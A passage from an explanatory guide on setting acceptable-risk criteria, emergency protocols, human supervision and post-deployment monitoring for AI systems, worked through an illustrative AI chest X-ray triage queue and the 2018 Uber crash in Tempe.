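| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

The tank's shutdown function falls in SIL 3. The level also sets how strict the requirements are for design, software and procedures, because a calculated failure rate leaves out some kinds of fault. But following all the practices for SIL 3 does not show that a system fails as rarely as SIL 3 requires. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, call it "astonishing" that users of the standard still disagreed about what those practices prove.

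The bands suit the X-ray queue poorly. With 600 collapsed lungs a year, the hourly column would apply. Thirty misses a year is one every 292 hours, while even SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. So the model could not serve as the hospital's safety function, but it doesn't need to, because a radiologist reads every image. The hospital can instead state its target as the number of patients harmed per year.

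### Comparison with the present system

A team can also require the new system to be at least as safe as whatever it replaces. According to Lootz and colleagues, Norwegian offshore operators must be able to document that a new solution, such as AI, achieves the same level of safety. The new system may also replace a person. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

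With this kind of comparative criterion, the team doesn't have to say how many deaths are tolerable. But if the old queue was dangerous, a slight improvement on it would still pass. The result also depends on which measure is used. In the Hamburg simulation, AI more than halved the average wait for patients with a collapsed lung but lengthened the longest wait. The hospital's policy that no such patient should wait longer than under the manual queue is also comparative, and the AI could breach it by missing a single patient, whom others then overtake.

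### Reduction as far as practicable

The ALARP criterion, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", comes from British safety law and divides risks into three regions. An organisation may not run an unacceptable risk and does not have to reduce a broadly acceptable one. For risks in between, it must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. As Lundteigen notes, gross disproportion is not always easy to define, but an organisation should spend more on reducing a risk the closer it is to the unacceptable region.

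The AI Act has a related rule in Article 9(5), which requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the article as a version of ALARP, under which a provider may stop when further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. Article 9(5)'s wording is stricter, because a safeguard can be technically feasible but prohibitively expensive. Article 9(3) partly supports Teichmann's reading, since it limits the duty to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate. A provider that leaves out a feasible safeguard because of its cost should at least record its reasons.

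### The X-ray queue in numbers

The illustrative X-ray system misses 30 of the hospital's 600 collapsed lungs a year. Suppose that 1 missed patient in 50 deteriorates while waiting:

patients harmed per year = collapsed lungs × miss rate × share of missed patients who deteriorate

600 × 0.05 × 1/50 = 0.6

The plan's criterion is at most 0.25 patients harmed a year, or one every four years, so the system fails. The hospital cannot discover this by counting injuries, because even at a rate of 0.6 a year, there is a 55% chance that no patient is harmed in a given year. The team therefore has to examine the factors in the formula.

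Two possible remedies are a better model and a limit on how long any unflagged image may wait. If the limit cut the share of missed patients who deteriorate to 1 in 150, the same model would harm 30 × 1/150 = 0.2 patients a year, which meets the criterion and leaves a little room for extra misses.

| | Better model | Limit on waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Missed patients who deteriorate | 1 in 50 | 1 in 150 |
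| Misses allowed per year | 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 | 0.25 × 150 = 37.5 |
| Highest miss rate | 12.5 ÷ 600 = 2.08% | 37.5 ÷ 600 = 6.25% |
| Lowest sensitivity | about 97.9% | 93.75% |
| Positive cases to test, with no misses | 143 | 47 |

The hospital would reach a different verdict on the original system if it compared the system with the manual queue. If 1 in 50 of all 600 patients had deteriorated in that queue, the hospital would have seen 12 cases a year. The true figure was probably lower, because no flagged images were moving ahead of the others. Some flagged patients will also deteriorate under the system, which narrows the gap further. Even so, a hospital that rejected the system for exceeding 0.25 might leave its patients in a more dangerous queue.

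ALARP offers a sensible solution. A waiting limit costs little compared with developing a new model, so the hospital would struggle to justify omitting the limit. Even if the system meets the criterion, the provider should consider whether the better model is worth its cost, since using both remedies would reduce the expected harm to 12.5 × 1/150, or about 0.08 patients a year.

### How many cases the test needs

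The last row of the table follows from a short calculation. If the true miss rate is p, the system has a chance of 1 − p of detecting any one collapsed lung. Its chance of detecting all of n cases is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, a system whose miss rate is exactly at the limit should have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

Rounded up to whole numbers, n must be at least 143 for a limit of 2.08% (from 142.3) and at least 47 for a limit of 6.25% (from 46.4). A system worse than the limit is even less likely to pass. The 95% describes how well the test screens out bad systems, not the probability that a system that passed is good enough.

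At 600 positive cases a year, the hospital would need about twelve weeks to collect 143 and four weeks to collect 47. These are minimum numbers, and an adequate system can easily fail a test that allows no misses. A model with a true sensitivity of 95% meets the 93.75% requirement, yet it has only a 9% chance of detecting all 47 cases. Allowing one miss raises the numbers to 226 and 75. The 95% model is so close to the limit that the test would need more than 2,000 positive cases, over three years' worth at this hospital, to give it an 80% chance of passing. A provider may find it easier to pool cases from several hospitals or to build a more sensitive model.

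The waiting limit also requires evidence that only 1 missed patient in 150 deteriorates, which the figure of 47 doesn't cover. By the same formula, showing this directly would take 448 missed patients with no deterioration among them, or about 15 years of misses. The hospital would therefore have to rely on clinical studies and its own records of how patients fared after shorter and longer waits. The better model also depends on an estimate of how often missed patients deteriorate, 1 in 50, but the waiting limit adds the claim that the hospital's routine will lower that rate. This moves some of the burden of proof from the provider to the hospital.

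The calculation rests on assumptions that the plan should state:

- The cases are independent. Several X-rays of one patient count for less than the same number from different patients. The same applies to the two sides of one chest, which the Tokyo study counted separately.
- The test images resemble those in use. If all 143 cases come from fixed machines, a perfect score reveals little about portable ones.
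- The model and its settings stay the same during the test and after it.
- The testers know the right answer. If radiologists label the images and overlook the same small collapses as the model, those misses never enter the count.

### What testing cannot show

Small tests are enough for the X-ray queue because it can tolerate a miss rate of a few per cent, but flight controls must fail far less often. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing a single copy until its first failure would take about 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. According to a table from IEC 61508 that Daniels and Tudor reproduce, 95% confidence takes 300 failure-free demands for SIL 1 and 300,000 for SIL 4. For a function that runs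 continuously, SIL 4 takes 3 billion failure-free hours.

Fixing faults found in testing improves reliability less and less, because engineers tend to first find the faults that cause failures most often. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70.

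Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. An X-ray model is similar because a computer can quickly run it on years of archived images, although images with a confirmed diagnosis are scarce. But a model that brakes a car or monitors an oil well may need a failure rate far lower than its developers can show by testing.

Daniels and Tudor have a more basic objection, which is that software has no constant failure rate. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run perfectly for 35,040 hours and fail the next day. They quote the opposing view from a 2016 paper by Ladkin and Littlewood, who accept that a program fails every time the same circumstances recur, but argue that nobody knows when it will receive an input that makes it fail. Littlewood and Strigini likewise consider probability the natural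 way to express uncertainty. This view seems better for an X-ray model, because the model normally processes each image independently and its miss rate is meaningful as long as the mix of images stays the same. A new scanner could change that mix overnight, and Daniels and Tudor's objection would then apply.

The usual way around the limits of testing is to use more than one safeguard. In Lundteigen's tank example, the operator can replace the single shutdown function with one that fails at most once in 100 demands, backed by another safeguard that fails at most once in 20. Together they fail at most once in 2,000 demands, provided their failures are independent. By the formula above, showing that a single function meets this rate would take 5,990 failure-free demands, while showing the two separate rates would take 299 and 59.

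The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) recommends a layer of fixed rules that stops the AI component from acting outside safe limits. A structured argument, such as a safety case, then combines the test results with evidence about the design and the other safeguards.

This reply works well when the second safeguard is simple and physically different, such as a mechanical relief valve, but less well when both safeguards are complex software. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers worked separately from the same requirements, but their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that nobody can confirm independence by experiment at the very low failure rates in question. Combined evidence supports stronger claims than testing alone, but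 in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found that it still fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. When the evidence falls short, the honest choices are to keep the system out of use or to accept a less demanding target openly, as a political and social decision.

### Harms that resist a single number

A criterion of 0.25 harmed patients a year treats every patient alike and counts only one kind of harm. Many harms to fundamental rights do not fit such a criterion. Teichmann observes that the AI Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable bias or intrusion into privacy, and argues that deciding what is acceptable requires political and ethical judgement. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project on standards, notes that many methods exist for defining acceptable risks to health and safety, but methods for other risks are lacking.

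An overall rate can hide unequal treatment here, as it can in hiring. Setting separate limits for different groups and different harms partly fixes this. Suppose 60 of the hospital's 600 patients with a collapsed lung use wheelchairs and are X-rayed while seated. The system misses 12 of these 60 patients and 18 of the other 540. Its overall sensitivity is 95%, which satisfies the 93.75% requirement, but its sensitivity for wheelchair users is only 80%. The plan also needs a limit on false alarms, because the 0.25 covers only misses.

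Separate limits require more evidence. The hospital would need more than nine months to collect 47 positive cases among wheelchair users, and might need years for a smaller group. For such groups, the plan could call for cases from other hospitals, or for a radiologist to read their images first until there is enough evidence.

Limits for each group can reveal unequal treatment, but people must still decide how large a gap is fair. Some rights should be protected by a prohibition instead of a maximum rate of violations. If the hospital decides that the system must never use a patient's ethnicity to order the queue, the plan should prohibit that use outright, which the provider can verify in the design. A limit of, say, 1% of patients would permit what the rule is meant to forbid. For judgements that remain, such as what gap is fair, the plan can name who decides, require them to consult the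 patients affected, and have them record their reasons before the results arrive.

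## Safety protocols for failures and emergencies

A system that meets all its criteria will still fail sometimes. The hospital's model misses 30 collapsed lungs a year, and its server could crash during a night shift. A safety protocol is a written procedure that sets out what people and machines do when a stated condition occurs, so that nobody has to work it out during the emergency.

### The parts of a protocol

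A complete protocol has seven parts:

- The trigger is the condition that starts it, such as an image that has waited too long.
- The action is what a person or machine then does.
- The time limit is how long they have to do it.
- The person with authority can order the action without asking anyone else.
- The fallback is the safer state or method to which the operation switches when staff cannot rely on the AI system.
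- The record is what staff write down about the event.
- The condition for restart is what must be true before the system returns to use.

Without a restart condition, which is easy to overlook, staff may switch the system back on as soon as it seems to work, even if the fault remains. Records are often missing too. In Norway's petroleum industry, nobody had set criteria for reporting AI incidents by 2025, and the regulator had received no reports of such incidents, according to Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*. Without criteria, the lack of reports is weak evidence of how often AI fails there.

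Some industries scale their response to the level of danger. Mines in Western Australia use trigger action response plans, and WorkSafe WA's *Principal mining hazard management plan* gives an example with four levels. Level 1 is routine monitoring, level 2 calls for closer observation, level 3 restricts access or changes operations, and level 4 means immediate evacuation. The plan must state what workers, supervisors and managers each do at every level. These levels let staff respond to a small deviation without closing the mine, but they work only if danger builds slowly enough to pass through them. People under pressure may also decide the alarm is false and raise the threshold, so a protocol should forbid changes to a trigger while it is active.

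The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) recommends that hospitals agree on a procedure for serious safety concerns before they start using an AI product. If such a concern arises, the hospital should stop using the product until a corrective update is available. It should also have a named contact for reporting unexpected errors to the supplier.

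### Design first, then control, then information

A protocol controls a danger that remains in the system, so the team should first ask whether it can remove that danger. Article 9(5) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. Where appropriate, the provider must also add measures to control the risks it cannot eliminate. It must give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

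The article implies an order among the three kinds of measure by reserving control measures for risks that design has not removed, though it does not formally rank them. The order is practical because a design measure works even if no one remembers it, while a warning in a manual helps only if the person on duty has read it and recalls it in time.

If the provider tested the X-ray model only on adults, it could design the software to read the patient's age from the image file and refuse to rank a child's X-ray. As a control, the hospital could send every refused image to the front of the queue. The provider would also tell radiographers that the model covers only adults.

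*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), a later guide from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes a hypothetical hospital that lacked the first two measures. Its AI tool moved abnormal head scans up the reporting list but was not designed for children. When a child arrived with bleeding inside the skull, the radiographer noticed the abnormality but told nobody, assuming that the tool would flag it, and the report came several hours late. The hospital kept the tool for adults and changed its system to move every child's head scan to the top of the list automatically.

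### A protocol for the X-ray queue

The protocol below is for the illustrative hospital and covers what to do when an image waits too long or the AI system fails. All times are illustrative.

| Part | An image waits too long | The AI system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any image, flagged or not, has waited 90 minutes | The system returns no results for 10 minutes, or does not flag the hourly test image |
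| Action | The queue software moves the image to the front and alerts the duty radiologist | The radiographer on duty switches the system off and phones the radiologist, who first reads any images already flagged |
| Time limit | A radiologist reads the image within two hours of the X-ray | The ordinary queue is running within 15 minutes of the trigger |
| Person with authority | The duty radiologist, who may call in a colleague | The radiographer on duty, who needs no permission |
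| Fallback | A remote radiologist on call reads the image | The ordinary queue, in order of arrival, with the two-hour limit still in force |
| Record | Length of the wait, its cause and what the image showed | Time and type of failure, and all images processed since the last successful test |
| Condition for restart | The case closes when a radiologist has read the image | The provider has explained the fault, the system has passed the hospital's tests and the clinical safety lead has signed |

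The trigger comes 30 minutes before the limit because someone has to see the alert, finish another case and read the image. The fallback is needed because moving an image forward does not guarantee that anyone will read it. In the simulation by Baltruschat and colleagues, one patient with a collapsed lung still waited 16.3 hours under a similar rule, probably because of gaps in the radiologists' reporting. The hospital's calculation that a waiting limit makes the system safe enough holds only if staff keep to the limit.

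The clock that measures waiting times should run in the hospital's queue software. If it ran inside the AI system, one crash would stop both the ranking and the safeguard against bad ranking.

Staff will soon notice a system that has stopped, but they may not notice one that keeps running and finds nothing wrong with any image, so the hospital sends it an X-ray with a known collapsed lung every hour. This test catches a complete failure to detect problems, but it would probably miss a gradual loss of accuracy, which takes statistical monitoring to detect.

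The safety lead should also rehearse the protocol by switching the system off on an ordinary weekday. The rehearsal might reveal that the night staff don't have the remote radiologist's number.

### The main safeguards and how they fail

Limits on inputs are meant to keep a system within its operating conditions, but they fail when an image meets every formal limit and still differs from the training data, as when a new scanner changes the contrast. They can also leave a hospital with no plan for the inputs the system refuses. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) examined an AI-ordered list of chest X-rays at a hospital in Singapore. The system could not process images taken from the side, at an angle or of the top of the lungs, and the study excluded them, along with cases affected by system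 downtime. Those exclusions are reasonable in a study of reporting speed, but a hospital still needs these patients' images read, so its protocol has to send them to a person.

A simpler independent check does one narrow job, such as a pressure switch that can close a valve regardless of the model's output. Engineers can test such a device thoroughly, but it covers only dangers they can express as a simple rule. It can also interfere with the main system, which may tempt the team to disable it.

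Handing control to a person works only where danger develops slowly. The team can run a drill to measure how long a person takes to look up, understand the situation and act. If that is too long, the machine has to reach a safe state without help.

Shutdown is a good safeguard when stopping the system leaves people no worse off. The X-ray queue nearly meets this condition, because the hospital can go back to reading images in order of arrival. But if the hospital has cut radiologists since buying the system, the ordinary queue will be slower than it used to be, making the fallback more dangerous even though the protocol hasn't changed.

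Switching off the driving system of a moving driverless vehicle leaves nobody in control, and an abrupt stop in a motorway lane can cause a rear-end collision. Developers therefore plan for a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside. Reaching that condition can also be dangerous. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, but its fallback procedure had no check for a person under the car, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

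A chemical plant has a similar problem. Cutting the power may stop the pumps that cool a reaction while the reaction keeps producing heat. Engineers therefore design an emergency shutdown as a sequence of steps, such as stopping the supply of chemicals, keeping the cooling running and then releasing pressure. The protocol for such a system must list what has to keep running as well as what has to stop.

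### The Tempe crash

Nearly all these safeguards failed in Tempe on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds before the crash from the car's data and a video of the operator. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

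| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside its path |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | About 45 | The system reclassifies her repeatedly, as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The system detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
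| 1.2 | 43.2 | The system detects a bicycle directly in its path, too late to steer around; it holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | 43 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The second ends; the system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | The operator brakes |

The system detected Herzberg early but reacted late because it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Without those positions, it could not predict her steady movement across the road. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside a crosswalk, but its software did not account for them.

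The one-second delay was deliberate. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the operator got no alert when the second began. When it ended, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By a rough calculation from the speeds in the table, braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20. (This ignores the time the brakes take to build up force, which the system also restricted.)

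The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency brake provided an independent check, but Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sources of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With its emergency brake active, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British test centre, recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, a standard Volvo also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

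The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show throughout the trip and spent 34% of the driving time looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, and it named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

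The investigators also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash. About five months earlier, the company had cut the crew from two operators to one so that it could run more cars. It rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing its operators, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It had no formal safety plan or safety division, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, doubled as safety manager. Uber had a reason for each safeguard it removed or weakened, but nobody was responsible for noticing that the automatic brake, the second operator and hard braking to soften a crash were all missing at once, which left safety dependent on one person's attention.

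Uber stopped testing the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. When the company resumed in December 2018, it drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. It had changed the radar frequencies so that Volvo's automatic emergency braking could stay enabled, and it had removed the one-second delay before braking. The system now kept an object's earlier positions, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked hard even when that could only make a crash less severe. Two people rode in each car. A camera monitored the one in the driver's seat, and a chime sounded if that person looked away for several seconds. Uber also set up an independent safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop. In the company's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash.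 Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020.

Regulators changed less. The NTSB asked NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, to require and evaluate a safety self-assessment from every company that tests automated vehicles on public roads. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, the assessments were voluntary and only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for still having no process for approving tests. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but this requirement applies only after a crash has happened.

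### Will a human supervisor catch the errors?

Havtil finds that many petroleum companies rely, as Uber did, on people to monitor AI constantly and step in when it fails. This works only if the supervisor notices the error, understands it, and has the time and authority to act.

Noticing failures is difficult because people's attention declines over time. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments, volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and were asked to report its occasional double jumps. They missed more as time went on. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the decades of research that followed and name radiology and road safety among the fields where such lapses matter. A reliable system makes the problem worse because people are less likely to detect rare failures. In the illustrative hospital, only one X-ray in 2,000 shows a collapsed lung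 that the system missed, so someone whose only job was to look for those misses could work for weeks without finding one.

A supervisor who notices that something is wrong may still not understand it. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a 2026 study of people supervising automation, describes how passive supervisors lose the ability to predict what the system will do and, when it fails, may struggle to find the source of the problem and choose the right response.

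The supervisor may also believe the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

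| Radiologists | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the percentages may not carry over to practice. Other experiments have found smaller effects. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, found that correct feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8, or by 9.6 among students. Based on the figures for all participants, AI would improve overall accuracy if it were right more than about a quarter of the time. A hospital could therefore truthfully report that its staff are more accurate with AI, even though they are less accurate when the AI is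 wrong and the hospital needs them to catch the error.

There is also evidence that automation bias is not a large effect. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the other nine used online workers who have no stake in the answer and earn more by finishing quickly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found a rate of automation bias below 10% in both groups.

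Effort seems to be part of the explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A hospital can therefore make overruling the system as quick as agreeing with it.

Most of these experiments test whether people follow wrong advice. In the X-ray queue, the risk is instead that people overlook what the system failed to flag. Radiologists in the Singapore study removed at least one AI finding from 46.7% of the X-rays, so they were willing to overrule the system, but they added a finding it had not flagged in only 3.1%. The system may have missed very little, or the radiologists may have looked less carefully where it had marked nothing. Sridharan and colleagues did not set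 out to measure diagnostic accuracy, so their figures cannot show which explanation is right.

Whether supervisors have the time and authority to intervene depends more on the organisation than on the supervisor's mind. A radiologist has minutes to study an X-ray, whereas the Tempe operator had a fifth of a second between the alert and the impact. A night-shift radiographer who must find a manager before switching the system off will probably hesitate, so the hospital's protocol doesn't require permission.

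A person is therefore least likely to catch errors when only watching a reliable machine, and more likely to catch them when doing the whole task anyway. The hospital's radiologist does the whole task, provided that the flag changes only when the radiologist reads an image and not how carefully. Training can help a little. In an experiment with 175 students who classified tissue samples with AI advice, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning about the AI's mistakes reduced the AI's influence on them. But a warning is the last of the three measures in Article 9, and a team should not use one in place of a safeguard it could build.

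The hospital's safety lead could also test the assumption by slipping archived X-rays with known collapsed lungs into the unflagged part of a practice queue and counting how many the radiologists find. If they find fewer than they do without the AI, the hospital cannot treat their reading as a full safeguard in its safety case.

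## Monitoring in use and control of changes

A practice queue of archived X-rays shows how well the radiologists do on one day. Afterwards the scanners, the patients and the staff's habits will change, and the provider may change the model too. The safety plan therefore needs a monitoring plan, which sets out how the hospital and the provider will notice if the system becomes less safe. It also needs change control, which is the set of rules for altering the system.

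### What a monitoring plan must define

For each thing it covers, a monitoring plan has to define:

- what the team measures, such as the number of collapsed lungs the system failed to flag
- where the true outcome comes from, and how long it takes to arrive
- who looks at the result, and on what date
- the trigger, meaning the result that requires a response
- the action that the trigger requires, which staff carry out under the safety protocol

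Teams often leave out the person and the date, and the figures then sit in a dashboard that nobody opens.

How to establish the true outcome is usually the hardest item to settle. In the X-ray queue, the radiologist's report arrives within two hours, but the radiologist can miss the same small lung collapse that the model missed. A CT scan is more reliable, but few patients have one, and it may come days later. The hospital could use the reports for a monthly count and search later records for patients who needed a chest drain soon after a "normal" X-ray.

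In other settings, the operator may never learn whether a prediction was right. An employer does not find out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. A sepsis alert that prompts early treatment can prevent the illness it predicted, so a useful warning looks like a false alarm in the records. A plan for such a system has to include a way to collect the missing evidence, for instance by having recruiters interview a few randomly chosen applicants from below the cut-off.

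### What each kind of monitoring can miss

| What the team watches | Example from the X-ray queue | Fault it can reveal | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Image contrast, patients' ages, share of portable X-rays | A new scanner produces unfamiliar images | A faulty update makes the model worse on familiar images |
| Outputs | Share of images flagged each day | The system suddenly flags almost nothing | The system flags the usual number of patients, but the wrong ones |
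| Outcomes | Confirmed collapsed lungs that the system did not flag | The model has become less accurate | Recent failures, and cases that nobody diagnosed |
| User behaviour | Time radiologists spend on unflagged images | Staff have come to rely on the flag | A model error that does not change how staff work |
| Near misses | A nurse spots an unflagged patient in time | A safeguard is carrying more weight than planned | Anything that staff do not notice or report |

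Inputs and outputs are available immediately, but a change in them may be harmless. Outcomes, which arrive later, show whether patients are at risk. A plan that monitors both can use early changes in inputs and outputs to decide when to investigate further. For example, if the contrast of the X-ray images shifts, the safety lead can have a second radiologist check that week's unflagged X-rays without waiting for the monthly count.

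A fall in near-miss reports may mean that the system has improved or that staff have stopped filing them. A hospital can partly distinguish between these explanations by comparing the reports with the near misses it finds in its own records.

### Kinds of drift

Drift is a change after release in a system's inputs, users or surroundings that makes the system less accurate or less safe. For a model that predicts a condition y from an image x, statisticians classify drift by which probability has changed.

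- In data drift, the mix of inputs P(x) changes. The hospital buys a new scanner, or starts to X-ray more patients lying down.
- In label drift, the frequency of the condition P(y) changes. A new trauma unit brings in more collapsed lungs.
- In concept drift, the relation between the two, P(y | x), changes. Doctors decide that very small collapses now need urgent attention, so an image that once belonged in the ordinary queue should be flagged.

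Data drift, concept drift and label drift each require a different response. The provider may be able to correct data drift by adjusting the new scanner's images to match the old ones. Concept drift requires new labels, because the labels in the old training data are no longer correct. Label drift may require no change to the model, but if the number of collapsed lungs doubles and sensitivity stays the same, the number of missed cases also doubles, so the hospital may need a stricter waiting limit.

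Users' behavior also changes over time. Radiologists who read every image carefully in the first month may skim the unflagged ones by the twelfth. Monitoring only the model would miss this change, even if the model's sensitivity stayed at 95% throughout.

Drift can be sudden, as after a software update, or too gradual to notice in any single month. Havtil, the Norwegian offshore regulator, names gradual loss of accuracy as one of the new safety risks of AI and concludes that AI models need more continuous monitoring than traditional systems.

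### Setting a trigger for the X-ray queue

The illustrative hospital has about 50 confirmed collapsed lungs a month. At 95% sensitivity the system misses 2.5 of them on average, but the number varies by chance, so one bad month proves little. Suppose the plan sets the trigger at six misses. If the system detects each case with probability s, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least k of n cases is

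P(at least k misses) = Σ C(n, i) (1 − s)^i s^(n − i), summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. With n = 50 and k = 6, the trigger fires in 3.8% of months when nothing is wrong. If sensitivity falls to 85%, it fires in 78% of months.

| Trigger (misses in 50 cases) | Fires at 95% sensitivity (false alarm) | Fires at 90% | Fires at 85% | Average time between false alarms |
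|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.0% | 75.0% | 95.4% | 4 months |
| 5 | 10.4% | 56.9% | 88.8% | 10 months |
| 6 | 3.8% | 38.4% | 78.1% | 2 years |
| 7 | 1.2% | 23.0% | 63.9% | 7 years |
| 8 | 0.3% | 12.2% | 48.1% | 26 years |

A lower trigger catches a decline sooner but causes more false alarms. At four misses, the hospital would investigate a healthy system about three times a year, and people would soon stop taking the alarm seriously. At eight misses, there would be almost no false alarms, but a fall to 85% would go unnoticed for about two months on average, compared with 1.3 months at a trigger of six. Each month of delay at 85% results in five extra misses.

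The trigger is set below the plan's lowest acceptable sensitivity, which is 93.75% with the waiting limit in force, to allow for chance. Four misses in 50 is an observed sensitivity of 92%, below that minimum, but a system that comfortably meets the minimum has a month like that about a quarter of the time. Because the trigger is lower, a month that doesn't reach it does not show that the system meets the minimum. A system with 90% sensitivity falls short, yet it stays under the trigger of six misses in 62% of months.

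A longer window helps with these smaller declines. Over a quarter, with 150 cases, a trigger at 13 misses has a 3.9% chance of a false alarm and about a 75% chance of catching a fall to 90%. Three monthly checks, each with a trigger at six misses, would catch it about as often (77%), but with an 11% chance of at least one false alarm per quarter. The quarterly check takes longer to detect a sudden collapse in accuracy, so a sensible plan uses both, with a higher monthly trigger for sudden faults.

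The plan should also define the trigger per 50 cases rather than per calendar month. If a winter month brought 100 collapsed lungs, a system that still detected 95% of them would miss six or more 38% of the time.

### Small hospitals

A hospital that sees five collapsed lungs a month cannot use this scheme. With the trigger set at two misses, false alarms would occur in only 2.3% of months, but a fall in sensitivity to 85% would set off the trigger in only 16% of months, so the hospital would take about six months on average to detect it. With the trigger set at one miss, false alarms would occur in 23% of months. Collecting 50 cases would take ten months.

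Ten such hospitals could pool their figures and detect a fault in the shared model as quickly as the large hospital does, but pooling can hide local faults. If a new scanner lowers sensitivity to 85% at one of the ten, the pooled trigger fires in only about 8% of months, hardly more often than when the model is working normally at all ten. The provider is the natural party to pool the outcomes because it shares every customer's interest in the model. Each hospital monitors its own inputs, since it has thousands of images a year but only a few dozen diagnoses.

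### How well organisations monitor deployed AI

Research in medicine suggests that much deployed AI gets less attention than this. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed a national survey from 2023. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated it for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to have done these evaluations. The answers were self-reported, and a hospital that tested a model only once, before deployment, could still say yes, so the share that monitors continuously may well be lower.

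National reporting does not fill the gap. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the US database of adverse events for about 950 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023, and concluded that the system is insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness. Its forms suit an event such as a broken pump, but a gradual loss of accuracy has no single date and perhaps no identifiable patient, so there may be nothing to enter.

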